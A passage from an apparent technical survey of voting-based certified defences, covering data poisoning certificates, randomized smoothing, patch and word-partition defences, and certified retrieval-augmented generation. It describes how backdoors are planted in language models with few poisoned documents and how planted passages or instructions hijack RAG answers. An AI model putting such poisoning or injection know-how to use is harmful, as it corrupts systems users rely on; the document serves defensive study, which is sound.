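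This is close to what Mohgaonkar and colleagues observed with their most strongly regularised type of model. On CIFAR-10, its median hardly changed with the number of parts until each part was so small that one flip could change a voter. When voters are fragile, so that a few flips can change one however much data it has, the number of flips an attacker needs depends mainly on the number of voters, and more parts help until the voters become too inaccurate. Since designers rarely know how many flips an ordinary network can withstand, the one-flip assumption remains the safe choice for most votes.

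### Certifying the training of a single network

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes a way to certify one network of ordinary width. Networks learn by adjusting their parameters after each batch of examples. Sosnin and colleagues keep track of every value that poisoning could give each parameter:

1. Start with the known initial value of each parameter.
2. For each batch, bound the possible adjustments if up to a stated number of its examples were poisoned and earlier poison had already moved the parameters.
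3. Widen each parameter's range to include all these adjustments.
4. After training, check whether every network within the final ranges gives the same answer to the test input.

The budget is the number of examples the attacker may poison in each batch. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the designer must also limit how much one example can change the parameters.

The method usually takes less than twice as long as normal training and stores one model instead of thousands. It also works for numerical predictions, such as steering angles, where there may be no majority answer to certify. But the bounds are often very loose, because the calculation assumes the attacker can choose the worst examples separately for each parameter, which is impossible with a real data set, and because the ranges widen with every training step. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches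 or fewer passes through the data than usual.

On MNIST with wrong labels, Sosnin and colleagues' method never beat a partition vote of 3,000 models, and it beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' label smoothing only when few labels were flipped. It was more useful for fine-tuning a model that had already learned to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing a condition missing from the original training. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels per batch could be corrupted.

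Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They used these bounds to estimate how many flips simple networks of finite width could withstand, then passed the results to EnsembleCert. On CIFAR-10 with few parts, the combined certificate was substantially stronger than the ordinary one. But for single models, ScaLabelCert gave much stronger guarantees than the gradient method.

### Certified counts and real attacks

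In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, Wang and Feizi poisoned far more images than any of their certificates covered. They altered existing images, and each alteration counts twice. The table gives success rates for a backdoor that uses a large black square.

| Voters | Most altered images a certificate could cover | Success with 32 altered | Success with 64 altered | Success with 128 altered |
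|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 0 | 54% | 82% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 51% | 65% | 89% |
| 16 | 4 | 23% | 57% | 84% |

Even the smallest attack, which altered only 0.0025% of the training set, was eight times larger than the best possible certificate for 16 voters.

Language models need much larger training sets, but attackers do not need proportionally more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant while the training text grew about 43-fold. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

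This is consistent with the conjecture, which allows the tolerable number of poisoned examples to grow with the data set. The conjecture concerns the best possible defence, whereas Souly and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can poison ordinary training. Their result shows that a designer cannot rely on clean text to offset the poisoned examples.

A partition vote could in principle stop an attack of fixed size, but each voter would have little training data. Certifying a single answer against a hypothetical 100 inserted documents would require at least 200 voters. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 200 voters would leave each with 1.3 billion, less than a quarter of what the smallest model in the experiments was trained on.

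A vote might resist more poison in practice than its certificate covers. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor in a language model needs a certain number of poisoned documents, and splitting the data gave extra protection on ImageNet under that same condition. If so, an attacker might have to plant that number of documents in each of many voters' parts of the data. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, and only a test on a vote of language models could confirm it.

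### Accuracy and cost at scale

Wang and Feizi's rule for choosing the number of voters gives the same ratio as the conjecture, *N*/*n*. On ImageNet this ratio was small for exact classification. Voting cost less accuracy on easier versions of the task, in which the system could name several of the 1,000 labels and only one had to be right:

| Voters | Right with 1 guess | Right with 10 guesses | Right with 100 guesses | Time to classify 50,000 images |
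|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.7% | 97.0% | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 69.8% | 92.7% | 28.9 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 59.6% | 88.7% | 47.2 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 48.4% | 83.2% | 119.4 seconds |

Voting may therefore be practical for broad categories even when it fails for fine distinctions on the same data set. A mail service might be able to use many voters to separate spam from legitimate mail, but only a few to identify which of 1,000 campaigns a message belongs to.

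To limit computation, Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by the square root of the number of voters. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so 16 networks at a quarter of the width should need about as much computation per image as one full network. Training them should take less computation than training one full network, because each sees only a sixteenth of the images. Training became faster, but classification became slower because some parts of the network, including the final layer that scores all 1,000 labels, shrink only in proportion to the width. Wang and Feizi expect the rule to save more time with wider networks or fewer classes.

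## How does voting protect against a corrupted input?

The certificates described so far protect a vote against corrupted training data. Suppose the spammer leaves the training data alone and edits his message instead. All nine filters read the whole message, so one changed word can change all nine votes, no matter how the service divided the reports among the filters. The service can limit the damage by showing each filter only some of the words. A changed word can then affect only the votes of the filters that see it, so the counting rule applies to words as it did to training examples.

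The best way to divide an input depends on how the attacker can change it. Hiding parts of an image works against an attacker who changes a few pixels or covers one area with a sticker. It fails against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, because every part of the image is then slightly corrupted. Randomized smoothing was designed for these small changes spread across the whole image.

### Voting over noisy copies

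Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the same network on every copy, counts each answer as one vote and returns the most common answer. The noise added to the pixels follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *σ*.

Cohen and colleagues measure the attacker's alteration by squaring the change at each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an alteration of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 8 each on the usual 0–255 scale.

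Even the smallest alteration to an image changes every noisy copy, so an attacker can affect every voter. But if the noise is much larger than the alteration, almost any noisy copy of the altered image could equally have come from the original, so the vote shares for the two images must be similar.

Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the winner's share of all possible noisy copies and *p<sub>B</sub>* the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration smaller than

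*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>B</sub>*))

can change the result. Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With *σ* = 0.5, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.9 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An alteration of that size could change 100 pixels by about 16 each on the scale of 0 to 255.

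The proof uses the same kind of argument as the bagging certificate. Among all networks that give the winner 90% of the copies of the original image, the one that loses the most votes when the image moves in a given direction has a straight boundary at right angles to that direction. For this network, an alteration of size *x* reduces the winner's share to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − *x*/*σ*), where Φ is the inverse of Φ<sup>−1</sup>. In the example, an alteration of 0.64 reduces the share from 90% to 50%.

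A cruder argument, closer to the counting rule, would bound how much the two sets of noisy copies differ and assume that the attacker controls the whole difference. It would certify a radius of only 0.52. The larger radius is the best provable from the vote shares alone, because the network with the straight boundary has those shares and changes its answer just beyond that radius.

A designer cannot run every possible noisy copy, so they have to estimate the vote shares from a sample, as in bagging. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8*σ*. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

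Predicting without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But the system abstains if the vote counts for the top two answers are too close to separate. An attacker can exploit this by altering the image by slightly less than the certified radius, so that the winner's share stays only just above one half. The ideal vote still has the same winner, as the certificate guarantees, but the running system will often abstain.

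The network also has to recognise noisy pictures, which look quite unlike ordinary ones, so designers train it on noisy examples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) quotes earlier results on CIFAR-10 for uniform noise, with alterations measured by the sum of the changes. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 69.8% for networks trained on noise and 10.2%, about the rate of random guessing, for networks trained without it.

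More noise increases the radius for given vote shares, but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| Radius | *σ* | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A network of the same design without smoothing reaches about 76%, so smoothing lowers accuracy by nine percentage points for the smallest of these certificates and 32 for the largest.

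*Position* (2025) still gives the formula as the standard form of certificate and describes this worst-case analysis as more effective than the alternatives based on differential privacy or information theory. Recent work has tried to reduce the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats the network as linear near each image, so that much of the effect of the noise can be calculated instead of sampled. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any network and does not need the linear approximation.

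*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that look for intrusions in network traffic. In every comparison, robustness against a fixed attack was higher than certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies, which makes the estimated vote shares very cautious, but part of the gap has other causes. The robustness figure leaves out samples that the system misclassified before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The attack was also prepared on a different model, and its alterations were measured differently from those covered by the certificate.

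### Showing each voter a few pixels

An attacker who may change a pixel by any amount can overwhelm the noise added to that pixel. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a defense against this attacker, randomized ablation, which hides most of the image from each voter. One network classifies many versions of the image, each showing a different random selection of *k* pixels, and the system returns the most common answer.

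Suppose the image has *d* pixels and the attacker changes *r* of them. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*d*, *k*) possible selections, and C(*d* − *r*, *k*) of them avoid every changed pixel. The probability that a voter sees at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(*d* − *r*, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*)

As in bagging, the attacker controls at most the share Δ of voters that his changes reach, so the result cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2Δ. Levine and Feizi mostly used a stricter condition, that the winner's share exceeds one half by more than Δ, because it requires estimating only the winner's share.

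An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each voter sees 45 of them, one changed pixel reaches 5.7% of the voters and eight changed pixels reach 37.8%. Certifying the image against eight changes therefore requires the winning class to have more than 87.8% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote could not be certified against more than 11 changes, since 12 changed pixels would reach just over half the voters.

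There are about 4 × 10<sup>73</sup> ways to choose 45 pixels, so these certificates also rely on sampling. Levine and Feizi ran 10,000 versions of each image to bound the winning share, with a 5% chance of error per image. The table gives the main trade-off, using the median radius over all test images, including those that the system got wrong:

| Data | Pixels shown | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy of an undefended network | Median radius in pixels |
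|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.29% | 99.1% | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 99.1% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.75% | 99.1% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 93.02% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.22% | 93.02% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 76.15% | 16 |

Showing each voter more pixels makes it more accurate but also exposes it to more of the attack, so the radius rises and then falls. The radii are small. On MNIST, an existing attack had to change a median of nine pixels to fool an undefended network, barely more than the eight the vote guarantees. In a test on 275 images, the same attack needed 31 against the vote, so the vote was much harder to fool in practice than its certificate guarantees.

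Voters should be able to tell a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi gave hidden pixels a special code that matches no real colour. A rival method published at about the same time replaced them with random colours, so the network could not tell which pixels were genuine. The rival method's median radius was four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet.

### Patches and bands

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels that are all next to each other. Voting protects poorly against this kind of change when each voter sees a random selection of pixels. Suppose an attacker covers a 5 × 5 square of a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image. If each voter sees 128 pixels chosen at random, about 97% of the voters will see part of the square. If each voter instead sees a vertical band four pixels wide, which also contains 128 pixels, only a quarter of them will.

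Levine and Feizi (2020) based a certificate on this in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. A band can start at any of the 32 columns, wrapping around at the right-hand edge, so there are 32 voters. If bands are *s* columns wide and the patch is *m* columns wide, a band touches the patch when it starts anywhere from *s* − 1 columns before the patch's first column to the patch's last column. One patch therefore has a spread of *m* + *s* − 1, and by the counting rule the result is safe if the margin is at least twice that number.

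With *s* = 4 and *m* = 5, the patch can affect eight votes, so the margin must be at least 16. Suppose "cat" beats "dog" by 24 to 8 and wins ties. At worst, the patch switches eight votes from "cat" to "dog", and "cat" still wins the 16–16 tie. If "dog" won ties, the margin would count as 15 and the image could not be certified.

There are only 32 bands, so the system can run the network on all of them. The certificate therefore needs no sampling, has no chance of error, and takes 32 runs instead of 10,000 or more. On CIFAR-10, using every band instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy by nearly seven percentage points.

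Running every band also makes it practical to let voters abstain or vote for several answers, depending on how strongly the network supports each one. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy from 22.20% to 53.22%. Many bands of an MNIST image are entirely black, and a vote for a digit based on a black band can only add noise to the count. On CIFAR-10, where every band contains some image content, abstaining made little difference.

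In 2020, Levine and Feizi reported that the band vote had a certified accuracy of 57.58% against 5 × 5 pixel patches on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 83.82% on clean images. The earlier certified defence, which tracked the range of values that a patch could produce inside the network, had reached 30.3% and 47.8% respectively. On ImageNet, the band vote had a certified accuracy of 13.9% against 42 × 42 patches and an accuracy of 44.6% on clean images.

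Several groups improved on these results over the next few years. PatchGuard certified more images, but *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that its guarantee disappeared if the patch was even slightly larger than the designer expected. Band votes don't have this weakness, because the best band width hardly depended on patch size. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), building the vote from vision transformers, a newer type of image network, reduced the computation it needed and significantly strengthened its guarantees, without a substantial drop in accuracy on clean images.

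Band votes depend heavily on the shape of the patch. At *s* = 4, a strip one pixel wide and 24 high exposes only four of the 32 votes. Turned on its side, the same strip exposes 27, which is more than any margin among 32 votes could withstand. *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) compared patch defences on rectangles of 24 pixels, and the certified accuracy of the band vote ranged from zero to 72.68%.

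### Giving each voter its own features

In randomized ablation and band voting, a single network casts all the votes. An attacker who poisons that network's training data may control every vote, and the certificates require that the data has not been poisoned. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, removes this requirement for many attacks by keeping the voters' features separate during training as well as at prediction.

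The method divides the features, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table, into *T* disjoint groups. Each voter trains on one group of features from every training example and uses only that group to classify a new input. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this as the transpose of partition aggregation, which gives each voter some of the examples and all of their features.

A corrupted feature reaches only one voter, whether the attacker corrupts it in the training data, the new input or both, so the spread is 1. The certified radius is therefore half the margin, rounded down, counted in features, and a feature corrupted in both places counts once. Suppose each column in a table of weather data comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every future input, and still change at most one vote. Partition aggregation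 would give no guarantee here, because every training example would contain a false reading.

The guarantee does not cover some attacks that partition aggregation handles well. One inserted example with false values in every column would corrupt every voter's training data. So would one wrong label, since every voter learns from all the labels. The main theorem assumes that the attacker does not change any labels.

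Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the method with a version of randomized ablation, published in 2022, that uses a tighter calculation. On the "Weather" dataset, a temperature forecast counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the actual value, and on "Ames", a predicted house price counts as correct if it is within 15%.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Weather | Ames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 1,024 | 784 | 128 | 352 |
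| Ablation: best median radius | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation: accuracy at that radius | 64.7% | 93.1% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Feature partition: accuracy at the same radius | 75.0% | 96.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| Feature partition: best median radius | 13 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Feature partition: accuracy at that radius | 62.4% | 87.2% | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Certification speed-up over ablation | 743× | 235× | 3,134× | 1,082× |

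The speed-up comes from running each voter only once, whereas ablation classifies 100,000 versions of the input. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation. At the settings that gave the best radii on the two image sets, training took about ten times as long as for ablation, although the voters can train in parallel.

The CIFAR-10 vote had 115 voters with about nine pixels each. Giving each voter every 115th pixel, so that its pixels were spread evenly over the picture, raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points over choosing pixels at random in the settings tested. Neighbouring pixels usually carry much the same information, so an even spread gives each voter more information. On the tabular datasets, where the columns have no natural order, neither method was consistently better.

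Feature partitioning also did better on the tabular data because its voters can be decision trees, which usually suit such data but which ablation generally rules out. This does not explain the whole advantage, because feature partitioning still did better than ablation when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to the simple linear models they used for ablation.

The method's guarantee does not depend on the shape of the patch. It certified 41.60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against changes to any 24 pixels, whether in one patch or scattered over the image. But for a 5 × 5 square, it certified only 40.95%, compared with 57.69% for the band vote. The band vote therefore gives a stronger guarantee when the attacker is known to be limited to one compact patch.

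### Backdoors that need a trigger

A backdoor attack corrupts both the training data and the input. The spammer plants messages containing an odd phrase, labelled as legitimate, and later puts the phrase in the message he wants delivered. A certificate for the training data alone covers this attack only if filters trained on clean data would have blocked the message with the phrase in it.

Backdoors also tend to involve more poisoned examples than these certificates can cover. SST-2, a film-review dataset for testing sentiment analysis, has 6,920 training sentences. An attacker who plants a trigger in 10% of them alters 692. Each alteration counts twice, so partition aggregation would need at least 2,768 voters in unanimous agreement, each trained on two or three sentences.

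*PECAN* protects against the trigger by combining two kinds of certificate. It trains networks on disjoint parts of the data, then uses existing methods to certify each network against changes to its input. A network's vote stays the same if its part of the data contains no poison and the trigger is too small to change its output. In tests on images and malware, real backdoor attacks had a success rate an order of magnitude lower against *PECAN* than against a range of other defences. The number of poisoned examples still limits the guarantee, because each one can affect a different network.

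Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, avoid that limit for text by dividing the words instead of the examples:

1. Hash every word to one of *m* groups, so that the same word always goes to the same group.
2. Split each training text into *m* shorter texts, one for each group, and give each of them the original label.
3. Sort the words in each shorter text into a fixed order.
4. Train one voter on each group.
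5. Split a new text in the same way, show each voter its own group and return the most common answer.

As in partition aggregation, the hash stops an inserted item from moving the others to different groups. The sorting deals with triggers that use an unusual sentence structure, such as opening every review with "when it comes to this film". Rearranging a sentence doesn't change the sorted groups, so only the added words matter.

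Suppose the mail service divides words among its nine filters and the vote on a message is 7 to 2. A trigger made of two different words can affect at most two filters, so it cannot change the verdict, however many training messages contain it and however often it appears in them. A trigger of three different words might change it. Pei and colleagues call this limit, here two words, the certified size, and it is again half the margin.

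The guarantee covers the trigger but not the wrong labels that often come with it. All nine filters receive the label of every text, so a relabelled message affects them all. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the poisoned system with one trained on the same wrong labels without the trigger. In their experiments, they relabelled randomly chosen texts, but a real attacker could choose the texts whose wrong labels do the most harm. If the attacker plants triggers only in texts that already have the label he wants, no labels change and the comparison is with a system trained on clean data.

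A given trigger corrupts the same groups in every message, so the attacker cannot choose new groups for each test input. With seven groups and a two-word trigger, there are only 21 pairs of groups to consider. Pei and colleagues count how many test texts would remain certified for each pair and report the worst result. This is a collective certificate with few enough cases to check them all.

The tests used votes with three, five and seven groups, which can cover triggers of at most one, two and three words respectively. Partition aggregation and bagging gave no meaningful guarantee even against a one-word trigger, whether 1% or 10% of the training texts were poisoned.

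The drawback is that each voter receives only a few words, out of order. An SST-2 sentence has 19 words on average, so with seven groups a voter classifies it from fewer than three. Accuracy falls as the number of groups grows, which in practice restricts the guarantee to short triggers. Pei and colleagues also describe a variant in which the voters train on words in their original order and receive each new text in full. This variant is more accurate, but its guarantee no longer holds because unpoisoned voters also receive the trigger.

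## Can a vote over generated text be certified?

In every vote described so far, the voters choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model generates free text, so the counting argument fails in several ways.

Correct answers can differ in wording. Suppose a shop's assistant finds ten web pages about its returns policy and writes one answer from each. The eight genuine pages lead to eight different wordings of the same fact, such as "You have 30 days" and "Returns close after thirty days". The two planted pages both lead to "You have 60 days". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the false one wins with two votes, because each correct wording gets only one.

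The number of possible replies is also enormous. Ghitu and Wicker give typical figures of 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and 100 tokens in a reply, which allow about 10<sup>470</sup> different replies. Most changes to a reply are harmless, so a proof that no token can change is often stricter than necessary.

Finally, a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged, so it no longer applies if an attacker can change any of them.

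### Answering from each document separately

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model with the question. The model usually reads them all together, so one planted passage can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the passages into groups, by default one passage per group, and has the same model answer from each group separately. Each group is then a voter, and a planted passage can corrupt only its own group.

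For multiple-choice questions, an ordinary vote is enough. Suppose the system retrieves the ten highest-ranked passages, and an attacker plants one that pushes out the lowest-ranked. If the winning option leads by more than one vote among the remaining nine, the attacker cannot reverse the result. Each planted passage narrows this lead by one vote instead of two, because the count already excludes the passage it pushed out.

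For free text, Xiang and colleagues combine the answers in one of two ways. The simpler method uses keywords:

1. Ask the model to answer from each group, or to reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
2. Extract the keywords and short phrases from each answer, and count each of them once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords that appear in enough answers.
4. Sort these keywords alphabetically and ask the model to answer the question from them, without showing it any passages.

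Counting a keyword once per answer prevents a planted passage from raising the keyword's count by repeating it. Sorting the keywords prevents the attacker from influencing their order.

Suppose the assistant keeps keywords that appear in at least two answers. Among the answers from nine genuine pages, seven contain "30 days" and one contains "unopened". A planted page can raise the count of any keyword by one. "30 days" is always kept, and "60 days" can reach only one mention, so it is never kept. The attacker controls only whether "unopened" is kept, so the final model can receive only two keyword lists. The certification program runs the model on both and records the worse answer. With more borderline keywords, the program tries every combination, and certification fails if there are more than 15 such keywords.

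The second method combines the answers while the model is writing them. For each new token, the model uses each group separately to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. If the leading token's total exceeds the next one's by more than a threshold *η*, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, which no planted passage can affect.

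A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, because no probability exceeds 1. Let *L* be the lead among the genuine passages that remain, and *r* the number of planted ones. The next token then depends on *L* as follows:

| Lead among genuine passages | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| *L* > *η* + *r* | the leading token |
| \|*η* − *r*\| < *L* ≤ *η* + *r* | the leading token or the model's own choice |
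| 0 < *L* ≤ *η* − *r* | the model's own choice |
| anything else | any token, so certification fails |

When two tokens are possible, the certification program follows both, so the possible replies form a tree. With *η* = 0 and one planted passage, certification fails unless the lead exceeds 1 at every token. Raising *η* to 4 means certification almost never fails because the lead is too small, but the model must rely on its own memory whenever the lead is 3 or less.

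### What RobustRAG guarantees

Unlike the certificates in earlier sections, this one allows the reply to change. The certification program lists every reply that an attacker could cause, scores each against a reference answer and reports the lowest score. The final answer is guaranteed to score at least this well, whatever the planted passages contain. For short questions, where a reply scores 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, a certified score of 1 means that the correct answer will always appear. A reply that gave both "30 days" and "60 days" would also score 1 if either was the reference answer.

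The calculation needs a reference answer and passages known to be genuine, so it measures how robust the system is on test questions. The shop's assistant could not run it on a customer's new question, whereas an ordinary vote certificate needs only the votes.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, an open model. The score for questions is the percentage answered correctly. Another language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

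| Task | No passages | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 21 | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 2 | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, probabilities | 2 | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 10 | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 10 | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, keywords | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
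| Biographies, probabilities, *η* = 4 | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The first three columns of results are for questions without an attack. On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, certified accuracy halved from multiple choice to free text, while accuracy without an attack fell much less. The tests used 100 questions per collection and 50 biographies, so differences of a few points mean little.

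With Mistral-7B, another open model, biographies written with *η* = 4 had a certified score of 51.2. Their score without an attack was 63.4, only four points above the model's score with no passages, which means much of that robustness came from ignoring the search results. For the setting with *η* = 1, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random sample of 100 possible replies because there were too many to check. The worst reply in a sample may be better than the worst reply overall, so those figures are estimates rather than proofs.

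RobustRAG also reduced the success of real attacks. Planted instructions made ordinary RAG with Llama-2-7B give the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the RealtimeQA questions, compared with 12% when RobustRAG combined keywords and 5% when it combined probabilities. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Larger groups of passages give the model more context but leave fewer voters. Questions whose answer combines facts from several passages remain difficult. No setting can certify an answer when half of the passages are planted, since the genuine ones no longer outnumber them.

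### Guarantees that stop before the answer

Two defences published in the summer of 2026 call the answering model once instead of many times. They compare the retrieved passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their theorems cover the embeddings or the choice of passages, but do not guarantee the answer.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages. Eight passages, for instance, give 56 subsets of three. The method joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector and finds the subset at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. It then averages the embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question, and passes the result to the model.

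The theorem limits how far planted passages can rotate the vector at the centre of the cluster. It requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted passages. This condition holds with one planted passage among eight, which leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but not with two, which leaves only 20. Tan and colleagues' main tests poisoned 20% of eight passages, or 1.6 passages, so the guarantee covers those tests only if the number was rounded down to one.

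The permitted angles are also large. Under attack, the average bound ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, questions and attack. Two vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure. Even a small angle would not guarantee an unchanged answer, because the theorem does not establish how far the vector can turn before the model changes its answer.

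The evidence that the answers are robust is therefore experimental. Attacks succeeded on at most 9% of questions in the main tests. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, Tan and colleagues measured 62% accuracy and 1% attack success for PRA-RAG, compared with 66% and 9% for RobustRAG with keywords. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 27.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the planted documents. A separate, smaller model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the method records how each document shifts the model's internal state. The method subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the documents' shared topic, and looks for documents whose remaining shift differs from the majority's. It keeps at most half of the documents and gives them to the answering model.

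Quan and colleagues prove that every document the defense keeps is genuine if planted documents are a minority, genuine documents cluster together, and planted ones lie far enough from that cluster. The defender cannot check the last two conditions without knowing which documents are planted. The theorem does not apply if an attacker's false document produces an ordinary shift, because that document then lies too close to the genuine ones.

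The theorem's conditions are demanding. With one planted document in ten, the centre of the genuine documents must be more than 1.25 times as far from zero as the two most distant genuine documents are from each other. Subtracting the average makes the ten shifts add up to zero, so the centre of the nine genuine ones is only a ninth as far from zero as the planted one. The planted document must therefore be more than 11 times as far from the overall average as any two genuine documents are from each other.

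In tests with one planted document in ten, attacks still succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions. These successes are consistent with the theorem, because its conditions may have failed or the model may have answered wrongly from genuine documents. With four planted documents in ten, still a minority, wrong answers chosen by the attacker outnumbered correct ones. Filtering also removed useful material. Without an attack, accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower than with ordinary RAG for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 5 points lower for Mistral-7B.

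RobustRAG's guarantee is the strongest of the three because its certification program runs the answering model on every input an attacker could produce. The other two methods would need further proof that a small change in the embedding, or a clean set of documents, leads to an acceptable answer.

### Stability and validity

An attacker can also poison the examples that developers use to fine-tune a general language model for a particular task. Partition aggregation applies here too. Developers fine-tune each copy of the model on a separate part of the examples, and the copies vote on the next token. Levine and Feizi's certificate then shows how many poisoned examples it would take to change that token.

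Ghitu and Wicker contrast this guarantee, stability, with validity, which means that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. Poisoning that makes a reply about cleaning a worktop begin with "To" instead of "You" violates stability but does no harm, whereas poisoning that makes it tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, violates validity. They certify validity with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation.

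Suppose 20 voters choose the next word after "Mix the bleach with", and each poisoned example can change one vote:

| Next word | Votes |
|---|---|
| water | 10 |
| cold | 6 |
| warm | 3 |
| ammonia | 1 |

Switching two voters from "water" to "cold" only produces a tie, but switching three makes "cold" win by 9 to 7. Three poisoned examples can therefore change the word, but the new word is harmless.

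Making "ammonia" win is harder because it must overtake every rival. After *x* changed votes, it has at most 1 + *x*, so to win outright each rival must have no more than *x*. The attacker has to take away every vote above that limit, and each change takes away at most one:

| Changed votes | Most votes for "ammonia" | Most a rival may keep | Votes to take from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 from "water" and 2 from "cold" |
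| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 from "water" and 1 from "cold" |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 from "water" |

Four changes would have to remove eight votes, and five would have to remove six, so both are impossible. Six changes are enough. Five could leave "ammonia" and "cold" tied at six votes each, so a designer who wants the larger guarantee must make sure that "ammonia" loses ties.

In general, let the target have *v<sub>t</sub>* votes and each rival *i* have *v<sub>i</sub>*. The smallest number of changes that makes the target win outright is the smallest *x* for which

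Σ max(0, *v<sub>i</sub>* − (*v<sub>t</sub>* + *x* − 1)) ≤ *x*

where the sum runs over all the rivals. The left side is the number of votes that the attacker must take from them. Ghitu and Wicker's validity radius is this number, so a radius of six covers only five changes.

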